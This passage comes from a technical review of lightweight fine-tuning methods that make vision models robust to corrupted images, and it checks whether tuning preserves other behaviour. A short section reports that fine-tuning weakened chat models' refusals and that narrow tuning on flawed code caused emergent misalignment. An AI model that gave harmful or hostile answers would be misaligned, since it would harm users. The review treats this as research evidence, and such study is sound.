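On LVIS, GaRA-SAM gained 12.0 points under corruption. Its clean score rose by 11.2 points, and the gap between clean and corrupted scores narrowed by only 0.8. Ordinary LoRA at rank 128 gained 10.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to segment LVIS objects, and the gates added a little.

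Results on traffic-camera and dolphin images, which the model was not trained on, are better evidence of robustness. Corrupted IoU on these images rose from 74.4 to 77.6, and 2.1 of those 3.2 points came from a narrower gap between clean and corrupted IoU.

To motivate the gates, Lee and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best LoRA rank for each image. This beat any fixed rank by a wide margin, but it would do so even if the differences between ranks were random. Suppose rank 16 scores 70 on one image and 80 on another, while rank 128 scores 80 and 70. Both average 75, but choosing the better score for each image gives 80.

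In the ablations, a single gated set of 256 terms reached a corrupted IoU of 73.3, no better than ordinary rank-256 LoRA, and its clean IoU was lower. A single gated set of 16 terms reached a corrupted IoU of 76.2. Splitting the terms into a small and a large set evidently mattered as much as gating them.

Because the method needs no clean version of each image, it can train on photographs taken in real fog, rain or darkness. Two versions were tested on ACDC, a set of driving scenes in bad conditions that was not in either version's training data. The version trained on synthetic corruptions scored 71.6, and the one trained on real degraded images scored 88.8. Some of that gain may come from the labelled driving scenes in the real training data rather than from the real weather.

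GaRA-SAM's update changes with the image, so it can't be merged into the weights. GaRA-SAM processed 2.6 images per second, compared with 2.9 for SAM. The update also isn't very small, since the low-rank matrices alone have about 40 million entries with SAM's ViT-L encoder.

### DARA: a router and a frozen network

Xie and Xu (2026), in *DARA*, repair features for animal re-identification, which means finding other photographs of the same tiger, cow, dog or sea star in a gallery. They tested their method on MobileNetV2, a network with 3.15 million parameters. That is far too small to count as a foundation model, but the same kind of repair could fit a larger one. It works as follows:

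1. Fine-tune the whole network on clean images, then freeze it.
2. At each of two late stages, average the features over all positions in the image. Three low-rank modules, called experts, each compute a correction from this average.
3. A router scores the experts. Its inputs are nine image statistics, such as sharpness, contrast and signs of compression, and 16 learned features.
4. Keep the two experts with the highest scores, turn those scores into weights with a softmax, and add the weighted correction at every position.

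Router scores of 2, 1 and −1 give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The router receives no label for an image's corruption type. The experts and the router together add 15,571 parameters, or 0.49%.

The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the correct photographs come first in the ranking. In the main test, only the query photograph is corrupted. The table shows averages over four datasets.

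| Training | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, no tuning | 54.8 | 29.96 |
| Standard fine-tuning on clean images | 68.8 | 30.17 |
| Fine-tuning with AugMix | 74.8 | 41.67 |
| DARA | 69.2 | 55.70 |
| Full fine-tuning on corrupted images | 69.0 | 63.35 |

(AugMix trains on blends of several randomly altered versions of each image.)

Standard fine-tuning on clean images raised the clean score by 14 points but the corrupted score by only 0.2, so it added almost no robustness here. On corrupted images, DARA closed about 77% of the gap between standard and full fine-tuning (25.5 of 33.2 points).

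DARA and full fine-tuning on corrupted images both kept the clean score of their starting model, so these results don't show that freezing the backbone protected clean performance. DARA's advantage over full tuning is that it trains fewer parameters. AugMix had the best clean score by 5.6 points, and adding DARA to a network trained with AugMix might combine the two benefits.

DARA also helped with corruptions left out of training. It averaged 42.5 mAP on these, compared with 23.0 for standard fine-tuning, 30.0 for AugMix and 46.4 for full fine-tuning on corrupted images. On tigers, it beat full fine-tuning, 30.5 to 21.5.

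A test on a different herd of cattle was less encouraging. On corrupted queries, DARA scored 39.3, well above standard fine-tuning's 28.7 but only slightly above the untuned ImageNet network's 37.8. On clean images, the untuned network scored 61.2, standard fine-tuning 54.1 and DARA 55.0. Fine-tuning on the first herd had made the network worse at recognising the second, and DARA, which preserves the fine-tuned model's behaviour, recovered little of that loss.

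### When the router errs

A router that picks the wrong expert adds the wrong correction to the image's features. In DARA, the two weights always add up to 1, so the router can't switch the correction off. A clean image's features stay close to the original only if the chosen experts produce a small correction for it.

Mixing experts limits the damage to clean accuracy when the router gives the wrong expert a small weight, but not when it gives that expert a large one. Suppose a clean photograph has features $(1,\ 0)$. One expert would add $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$, a correction meant for blur, and another would add nothing. If the photograph is naturally soft and the router gives the blur expert a weight of 0.73, the features become about $(0.56,\ 0.58)$. Their cosine similarity to the original features is 0.69, so the photograph could easily be matched to the wrong animal. With a weight of 0.27, the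 similarity would be 0.97.

GaRA-SAM can in principle turn off every term for a clean image, but its errors can also be larger, because selecting the wrong set of terms replaces the entire update.

In Xie and Xu's ablation, learned routing averaged 55.7 mAP on corrupted queries, compared with 53.2 for an equal mix of all three experts and 51.8 for a single expert. Clean scores were about 69 in all three cases. A router that ignored the image might therefore score roughly 2.5 points lower on corrupted queries, as long as the experts had trained under the equal mix. Routing errors could lower scores more once the experts have specialised. To measure this, an engineer could shuffle the router's choices between test images and see how far clean and corrupted scores fall.

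### Matching the features of clean images

DARA also uses distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned network, the teacher, processes the clean photograph, while the adapted network processes a corrupted version. One part of the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two outputs. Another part compares the similarities that the two networks produce for each pair of photographs. If two photographs of the same tiger have a similarity of 0.8 under the teacher and their corrupted versions have a similarity of 0.5 under the adapted network, the penalty is $(0.8-0.5)^2 = 0.09$. Training concentrates on the pairs with the largest differences.

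Distillation raised the average corrupted score from 50.3 to 55.7. Without distillation, DARA's clean scores were 1.8 to 3.2 points below standard fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. Adding it recovered 1.5 to 3.1 points on those datasets but did not change the clean score on tigers.

Matching the features of clean and degraded images can also make a model worse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (*Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, ICML 2026) trained a vision-language model's image encoder on 75,000 pairs of clean and degraded images, solely to reduce the mean squared distance between the features of each pair. They tried full fine-tuning, LoRA and two kinds of adapter. The features moved closer together in every case, but the model did worse on its actual tasks than before tuning. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could do especially severe damage.

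For example, suppose a clean feature is either +1 or −1, equally often, and blur hides which it was. Guessing +1 or −1 at random gives an average squared error of 2, because half the guesses are off by 2. Always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 1. Training on squared distance therefore pushes the output toward 0, a value that no clean image produces and that the frozen language model has never had to process.

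Li, Xiao and colleagues add a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell clean features from corrected ones. The adapters train both to reduce the distance between the two and to fool the discriminator. In the example, the discriminator would easily detect 0, so the adapters would have to produce +1 or −1. These corrections would look like clean features, but about half would still be wrong because the blur removed the information needed to choose between the two values.

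The score on the corrupted part of R-Bench, which tests vision-language models on degraded images, rose only from 58.79 to 59.39, and another training run could plausibly erase that gain. Performance on clean images held up, though it had fallen with naive feature matching. The adapters add 17 milliseconds per image, whereas restoring each image first made the whole system about five times slower.

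Feature matching probably helped DARA but hurt here because the training objectives differed. DARA also trained on the animals' identities, and it matched the final features, which it compares directly when ranking photographs. Feature matching seems useful for restraining a model while it learns a task, but unreliable as a substitute for training on the task.

### Changing the architecture instead of the data

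All of these gains under corruption came from training on corrupted images. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot model's performance under corruption without using corrupted images in training. They started from VLA-Adapter, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Like most such models, it has a projector, a small network that converts visual features into inputs for the language model. Feature comparisons suggested that much of the damage from corruption appeared in the projector. They added a second path to it and retrained the model on the same clean demonstrations with the same settings.

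The new path looks at how features vary together across the image. Let $X$ hold the visual features, with one row per token, and let $Q$ and $V$ be learned transformations of it. Then

$$G = \sigma(\tau\, Q^\top X), \qquad \text{output} = \text{MLP}(X) + \tanh(\lambda)\, V G$$

Each entry of $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much one feature contributes to another. MLP is the original projector, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are learned. Like GaRA-SAM's update, $G$ changes with each image.

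On LIBERO, average success under 18 or 19 kinds of corruption at severities 3 to 5 rose from 58.5% to 79.1%, while clean success stayed at about 96%. The paper reports this as a 35.2% improvement, which is the relative change. At severity 5, success rose from 40.3% to 67.4%.

The gain almost disappeared on a second benchmark, CALVIN, where robots attempt five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar setting. On corrupted images, the average number of tasks completed rose only from 1.96 to 2.13, while both models averaged more than 4 on clean images. The new path may not help much when the setting is also unfamiliar.

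With a real robot, Fu and colleagues tested noise, blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover. Averaging their four tasks gives these success rates:

| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 21% | 36 points |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 44% | 16 points |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 82.5% | 48% | 34 points |

StableVLA doubled VLA-Adapter's success rate under disturbance without lowering clean success. Fu and colleagues also call it more robust than $\pi_{0.5}$ because disturbance reduced its success rate less. But $\pi_{0.5}$, a larger model with far more pretraining, still succeeded slightly more often under disturbance. That 4-point difference could be chance, since there were only ten attempts per task and condition.

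Fu and colleagues demonstrate the gain more convincingly than they explain it. They argue that noise is unrelated to the useful features and therefore gets a gate value near zero. But an unrelated feature would give the sigmoid an input near zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the feature would pass at half strength. The gate closes only for strongly negative inputs, which the model would have to learn to produce. The form of the gate clearly matters, though. Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax lowered the success rate on LIBERO to 62.8% with corrupted inputs and 89.6% with clean ones.

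### Data requirements

WiSE-FT and R-Adapter don't need matched pairs of clean and corrupted images. The methods with measured results above differ widely in what they need:

| Method | Clean–corrupted pairs | Labelled data in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter scaling, Soup-Adapters | No | 2 to 16 images per class |
| GaRA-SAM | No, but it needs degraded images | Masks from large segmentation datasets |
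| DARA | Yes | 752 to 3,730 images per dataset |
| Manifold-Adversarial Adapters | Yes | No task labels mentioned; the matching test used 75,000 image pairs |
| StableVLA | No | Full robot benchmarks; 200 to 1,000 demonstrations per real task |

Only adapter scaling and Soup-Adapters have results in the strict few-shot range, and those results cover natural shifts, not blur or smoke. DARA uses an average of 11 to 25 training images per animal, which is closer to that range than its total image count is. But its test images come from different animals, so this isn't the usual few-shot setting.

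Pairs of clean and corrupted images are easy to make if software can imitate the corruption. A surgical team can add artificial smoke to clear frames, but it can't photograph the same instant with and without real smoke. DARA would therefore depend on how realistic the simulated smoke is, while GaRA-SAM could train on real smoky frames if an expert labelled them.

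## Whether the interface and other behaviour survive

Tuning can change a model in ways that matter to its users even when clean accuracy stays the same or improves. Rashid and colleagues write that tuning made RobustEndoCLIP more robust "without changing the prompt-based interface". This phrase could mean any of five things, each with its own test.

| What survives | How to test it | Evidence for RobustEndoCLIP |
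|---|---|---|
| The same inputs and outputs | Run the existing software with the tuned model | Holds by construction |
| The same answers on clean inputs from the tuned task | Give both models the same images and count the answers that changed | Average accuracy only |
| Working prompts for classes outside the tuning data | Tune on some classes, then compare both models on the others | Not reported |
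| Unchanged performance on other tasks | Compare both models on tasks that tuning didn't cover | Not reported |
| The original model, once the update is removed | Compare weights and outputs with a saved copy | Not reported |

RobustEndoCLIP still takes an image and a list of prompts and returns the class with the highest similarity. Its text encoder is frozen, so each prompt produces the same vector as before. The interface survives in this sense, but it would also survive if training had filled VeRA's vectors with random numbers. Software that uses the image vectors directly would be affected, because the tuned model gives the same image a different vector. For example, a hospital that had stored SurgVLP's vectors for an image search would have to recompute them.

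Rashid and colleagues say the interface is useful because a hospital can query one model about surgical phases, tools, events and findings without training a classifier for each, and because label lists differ between hospitals. Both advantages depend on the model still handling unseen classes and other tasks after tuning, which they didn't test.

The missing tests would be fairly easy to run. An engineer could tune on half of the surgical phases in CholecT50 and test on the rest, or use that dataset's instrument labels to test prompts that name tools. If each dataset has its own update, the engineer could also try the gallbladder-surgery update on Kvasir. TEMSET-24K would be of little use, because SurgVLP scored only 2.82% there before tuning, so its score could hardly fall.

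### Right answers that turn wrong

Average accuracy counts only the difference between the answers that tuning fixes and those it breaks. If tuning fixes $F$ answers and breaks $B$ out of $N$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{F - B}{N}$$

Suppose an engineer gives 100 images to a model before and after tuning:

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 62 | 8 | 70 |
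| Wrong before tuning | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The update raises accuracy on 100 images from 70% to 80%, but 8 of the 70 answers that were right are now wrong. A different update could reach the same 80% by fixing 10 answers and breaking none. The model may also give a new wrong label to some of the 12 images it got wrong both times, which matters if some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

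RobustEndoCLIP's published scores give almost no information about how many previously correct answers tuning made wrong. On Kvasir's 1,200 test images, SurgVLP got 165 right and RobustEndoCLIP got 438. Tuning therefore fixed 273 more answers than it broke, but it could have broken anywhere from none to all of the original 165. Publishing both models' predictions for each image would give the exact number without another training run.

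Qi and Wang (2026) did count broken answers in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers written questions about images. They collected yes/no questions it had answered wrongly, removed those with doubtful labels, and tuned it on the rest with LoRA. The rank-32 update had 87 million parameters, all in the language model, and the image encoder stayed frozen.

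The main test used 747 pairs of questions that a person had labelled, chosen regardless of whether the original model answered them correctly. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly. Tuning raised accuracy from 87.4% to 92.4%. It fixed 73.8% of the wrong pairs (about 69) and broke 4.9% of the right ones (about 32), or nearly one broken for every two fixed.

The gains and losses fell on different kinds of question:

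| Question type | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Position (is the car above the skateboard?) | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Colour | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| Counting | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Whether an object is present | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Negation (is there no toaster?) | 88.7% | 79.7% |

The whole loss on negation came from questions about absent objects, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Only about 6% of the negation questions used for tuning were about absent objects. The model seems to have learned to associate the wording of negated questions with the answer that is right when the object is present.

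The usual test of such a repair would have hidden this, because it uses questions that the original model got wrong and so contains almost no right answers to break. On other such questions, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 82.8%, and on negation it reached 88.9%. Corruption benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem when the untuned model is close to guessing, so tests for broken answers have to include images that the untuned model got right.

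### Classes outside the tuning data

The training loss for a CLIP-style classifier contains only the classes in the tuning data. Ignoring the normalisation of the image vector $z_x$, the gradient for an image of class $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_x} = \tau\left(\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, z_{y'} - z_y\right)$$

The sum includes only the vectors for the tuned classes. Training therefore moves the image vector towards its own class and away from the other tuned classes, and any effect on everything else is accidental.

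Suppose an engineer tunes a model only to tell dogs from cats, and the update also moves the embeddings of fox photographs in the direction $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}$, the difference between the two text vectors. The text vectors have cosine similarities of 0.7 between dog and cat, 0.8 between dog and fox, and 0.75 between cat and fox. Moving a fox photograph's embedding by 0.1 times that difference raises its similarity to "dog" by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.03$ and to "fox" by only $0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.75) = 0.005$. If its similarity was 0.24 to "dog" and 0.26 to "fox" before tuning, the values are now 0.27 and 0.265, so the model labels the photograph "dog".

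The standard test for unseen classes is base-to-novel. Researchers split each dataset's classes into "base" and "novel" halves, tune on 16 images per base class, and measure accuracy on each half. *MMLoP* (2026) reports this test for zero-shot CLIP and plain CLIP-LoRA. The table gives the averages over 11 datasets and seven of the individual results, with zero-shot CLIP first in each pair.

| Dataset | Base classes | Novel classes |
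|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 69.3% → 85.3% | 74.2% → 70.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 77.6% | 68.1% → 68.8% |
| Caltech101 | 96.8% → 98.2% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 91.2% → 94.4% | 97.3% → 95.7% |
| Food101 | 90.1% → 86.8% | 91.2% → 86.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 63.4% → 83.9% | 74.9% → 65.5% |
| Flowers102 | 72.1% → 97.9% | 77.8% → 68.6% |
| Aircraft | 27.2% → 50.1% | 36.3% → 26.0% |

Plain LoRA gained 16 points on the classes it was tuned on and lost 3.6 on the others. The prompts still worked, but less well. The losses were largest for car models, flower species and aircraft types, where the classes look alike and tuning has to rely on fine detail. Accuracy did not fall on ImageNet's novel classes, perhaps because its 500 base classes cover a wide range of objects.

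Papers often combine base accuracy $B$ and novel accuracy $N$ in a harmonic mean, $2BN/(B+N)$. With CLIP-LoRA, this mean rose from 71.7% to 77.3% even though novel accuracy fell, so a hospital that wants to add its own classes should look at novel accuracy alone.

Base-to-novel is also an easier test than real use, because the model chooses only among the novel classes. For example, zero-shot CLIP's two ImageNet scores are both higher than the 66.7% it gets when choosing among all 1,000 classes. In the fox example, the model would compare the photograph only with novel classes, which don't include "dog", so the test would miss the error. A stricter test would have the model choose among all the classes.

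Some methods try to limit the loss of accuracy on novel classes during training. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *GLAD* that plain LoRA overfits when examples are few. They add a penalty for differences between the tuned model's predicted probabilities and the original's. If those probabilities cover only the tuned classes, the penalty protects novel classes only indirectly.

GLAD also changes the direction of each training step. It computes the ordinary gradient $g$, and a second gradient $g'$ after moving the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of $g'$, and then it mixes them:

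$$g_f = (1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,g'$$

With $g = (2,\ 0)$ and $g' = (-1,\ 1)$, removing the conflict changes $g'$ to $(0,\ 1)$, and mixing the two gradients with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a step based on $(1,\ 0.5)$. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Training on $g'$ alone preserved CLIP's generalisation but adapted poorly to the new task, so the mixture is a compromise between generalisation and adaptation.

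Peng and colleagues report that GLAD outperforms earlier methods on both base and novel classes. It also adds a small network that adjusts every class vector for each image. The user still writes the same prompts, but a program can no longer compute the class vectors once and use them unchanged for every image.

A simpler solution is to keep the original classifier for new classes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on frozen features for the base classes and uses the zero-shot classifier for the rest. With CLIP's text encoder, accuracy on new classes was 74.3%, which is CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy was 80.9%. With a stronger vision-language model, accuracy on new classes was 88.9%, again without training on them. High accuracy on new classes may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the tuning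 method.

Tuning can also slightly improve performance on unseen classes. In the same paper, two methods that keep learned prompts close to handwritten ones reached 86.8% and 86.3% on these classes, compared with 85.8% for the untuned model.

### SD-LoRA's results on new classes

Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *SD-LoRA*, report much higher novel accuracy for a LoRA method than plain CLIP-LoRA's 70.6%. During training, a second network connects patches of the image to their neighbours, to a summary of the whole image and to the class prompts. Its loss also updates the LoRA matrices in CLIP's image encoder, and the engineer discards the network afterwards. What remains is the tuned encoder and a cache of features from the labelled training images. The final scores add two parts:

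$$s(x) = L_{\text{zero-shot}}(x) + \omega\, L_{\text{cache}}(x)$$

The first part compares the new image with the prompts as usual. In the second, each cached image adds to the score for its own label, and images that more closely resemble the new one add more.

The evidence for SD-LoRA is good on classes with labelled images. With 16 images per class, it averaged 85.1% over four datasets, compared with 83.4% for LoRA with the same cache and training resolution. The claimed gain is much larger on novel classes, but it has no such matched comparison. SD-LoRA averaged 86.6% on novel classes, against 74.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 80.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison, a score Mohammad and colleagues copied from that method's paper.

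It is unclear how SD-LoRA reached 86.6%, because Mohammad and colleagues don't say what the cache holds for a novel class. The cache can't support predicting a class without images of it, but if it holds labelled images, the class is no longer unseen. SD-LoRA scored 98.2% on the novel half of Flowers102 and 96.9% on that of EuroSAT, close to the 98.3% and 94.0% it reached on the full datasets with 16 labelled images of every class. These scores would make sense if the cache did contain images of the novel classes, but the pattern doesn't hold for Aircraft, where SD-LoRA scored 43.8% on novel classes and 61.4% on the full dataset.

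SD-LoRA's results on other datasets raise the same question. After tuning on ImageNet alone, it averaged 75.0% on ten other datasets, where zero-shot CLIP averages 65.0%. On DTD, a texture dataset, it scored 61.6% against CLIP's 43.6%. A cache of ImageNet images can only add to the scores of ImageNet classes, so the tuned encoder would have to produce the whole gain. It's hard to see how learning to classify objects would improve texture classification by 18 points. Until someone repeats the test without the cache, these results are weak evidence that LoRA tuning preserves or improves performance on unseen classes.

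SD-LoRA's results on natural shifts are more ordinary. The table compares it with untuned CLIP and MaPLe, which trains prompts for both encoders.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 66.73% | 60.83% | 46.15% | 47.77% | 73.96% | 57.18% |
| MaPLe | 70.72% | 64.07% | 49.15% | 50.90% | 76.98% | 60.28% |
| SD-LoRA | 74.20% | 65.78% | 49.38% | 49.63% | 77.32% | 60.53% |

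Mohammad and colleagues average all five datasets, including ImageNet. Averaging the scores above in the same way puts SD-LoRA 0.9 points ahead of MaPLe, but the lead is 0.25 points on the four shifted datasets alone. Mohammad and colleagues don't include plain CLIP-LoRA, but in the few-shot comparison by Wang, Liu and Kong, LoRA averaged 60.63% on the same four datasets with an encoder of the same size. The extra training network therefore seems to add little or nothing under natural shift.

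### Other tasks after LoRA tuning

For CLIP, the best evidence about other tasks is still the comparison with VeFA, in which LoRA lowered accuracy on other datasets by an average of 4.5 points, while a more restricted update lowered it by 0.1. Qi and Wang's experiments show a different kind of loss, in which the model keeps an ability but stops using it.

The model was shown two images and asked which one matched a caption, then asked again with the opposite caption. The original model got both right in 74.3% of cases, and the tuned model in 49.6%. Before tuning, the model usually described both images and then chose, with a median answer of 131 tokens (words or parts of words). Afterwards it answered only "First" or "Second", and in about half the cases it picked the same image for both captions. Asking it to describe the images first recovered 10.7 of the lost percentage points on average.

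Half of the tuning data consisted of general examples, known as replay, which Qi and Wang had added to prevent forgetting. Many of these used the original model's own answers. Tuning on the replay data alone lowered the two-image score to 48.4%, so the questions the model had been tuned to repair were not the cause of the drop. Replay did protect other abilities, since the model lost 13.8 points on one general benchmark without it. But the replay data contained only single images. Adding two-image examples recovered 12.4 points on average, though the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points across training runs. Replay evidently has to include the kinds of task that the user wants the model to retain.

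The style of prompt also mattered. Qi and Wang used photographs of one object under another and asked whether the first object was under the second and whether it was on the second. The original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the photographs, and the tuned model for 26.4%. The tuned model nearly always answered yes to the first question, which was correct, but it usually answered yes to the second as well. When it had to choose from four captions, it picked the correct one for every one of these photographs. A test that used only one style of prompt could therefore show either no damage or a large drop in accuracy.

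A change in the style of answers can also look like a gain in ability. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the tuned model's official score rose by 6.5 points. But the official software couldn't read 7.4% of the original model's answers, compared with 1.2% of the tuned model's. With a better way of reading the answers, the two models scored 85.6% and 85.3%. Although tuning kept the same technical inputs and outputs, it changed the length and form of the answers, which can affect any program that reads them.

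Qi and Wang tested one model and tuned it on 12,000 pairs of questions, so their figures don't predict the effect of tuning on 16 images per class. A CLIP-style classifier doesn't describe an image before it answers, so tuning can't remove that behaviour. It does depend on the wording of its prompts, but Rashid and colleagues used a single template throughout.

### General conduct in language models

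Tuning can change how a language model responds to requests that have nothing to do with the tuning data. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that tuning chat models on harmless instructions made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Tuning on a handful of deliberately harmful examples had a much larger effect. The models they tested are now old, so the size of these effects is mainly of historical interest.

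In 2025, researchers described a broader change called emergent misalignment. After tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, some models gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA update. Other groups, including researchers at OpenAI, have since reproduced it in other models, though not necessarily with such a small update.

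The form of a rank-1 update suggests how this is possible. With $a$ as the single row of LoRA's $A$ and $b$ as the single column of its $B$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta W x = (a^\top x)\, b$$

The input determines the size and sign of the change, but the change always lies along $b$. If later layers respond to that direction in many contexts, training on one subject can affect answers about other subjects.

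These findings matter for RobustEndoCLIP because an update with few parameters can still have a broad effect. In an image encoder, a change along one direction could move many kinds of image towards the same class, which tests on unseen classes and other tasks would reveal. The findings don't suggest that RobustEndoCLIP will become hostile. It can only choose a label from a list, so it can't refuse requests or give advice, and it was tuned on correct labels for surgical images. The risk to general behaviour is more relevant to models that write text about images, such as Qwen3-VL or the medical model MedGemma.

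### Getting the original model back

The option of removing an update protects the original model only if removal is exact, although engineers sometimes treat it as a guarantee that tuning is safe. Rounding can make removal inexact once an update has been merged into the weights. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the update adds 0.003. The format can store 1.0 and 1.0078 but nothing in between, so the merged weight stays at 1.0. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 instead of returning to the original 1.0.

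Keeping the update separate avoids this. In RobustEndoCLIP, setting VeRA's vector $b$ to zero would restore the last layer exactly. Restoring the original model also means removing any other parts a method adds, such as SD-LoRA's cache or the network that adjusts GLAD's class vectors.

A backbone can also change while its weights are frozen. RobustEndoCLIP's image encoder is a ResNet-50, which normally contains batch normalisation layers that keep running averages of the features they process. In most software, these averages keep updating during tuning unless the engineer switches the layers to evaluation mode. If they do update, removing VeRA would leave a model that still differs from SurgVLP. Rashid and colleagues say that they froze the encoders but don't mention the averages. Comparing the stored averages with those in the original file, and the two models' outputs on a few hundred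 images, would show whether removing VeRA restores the original model.
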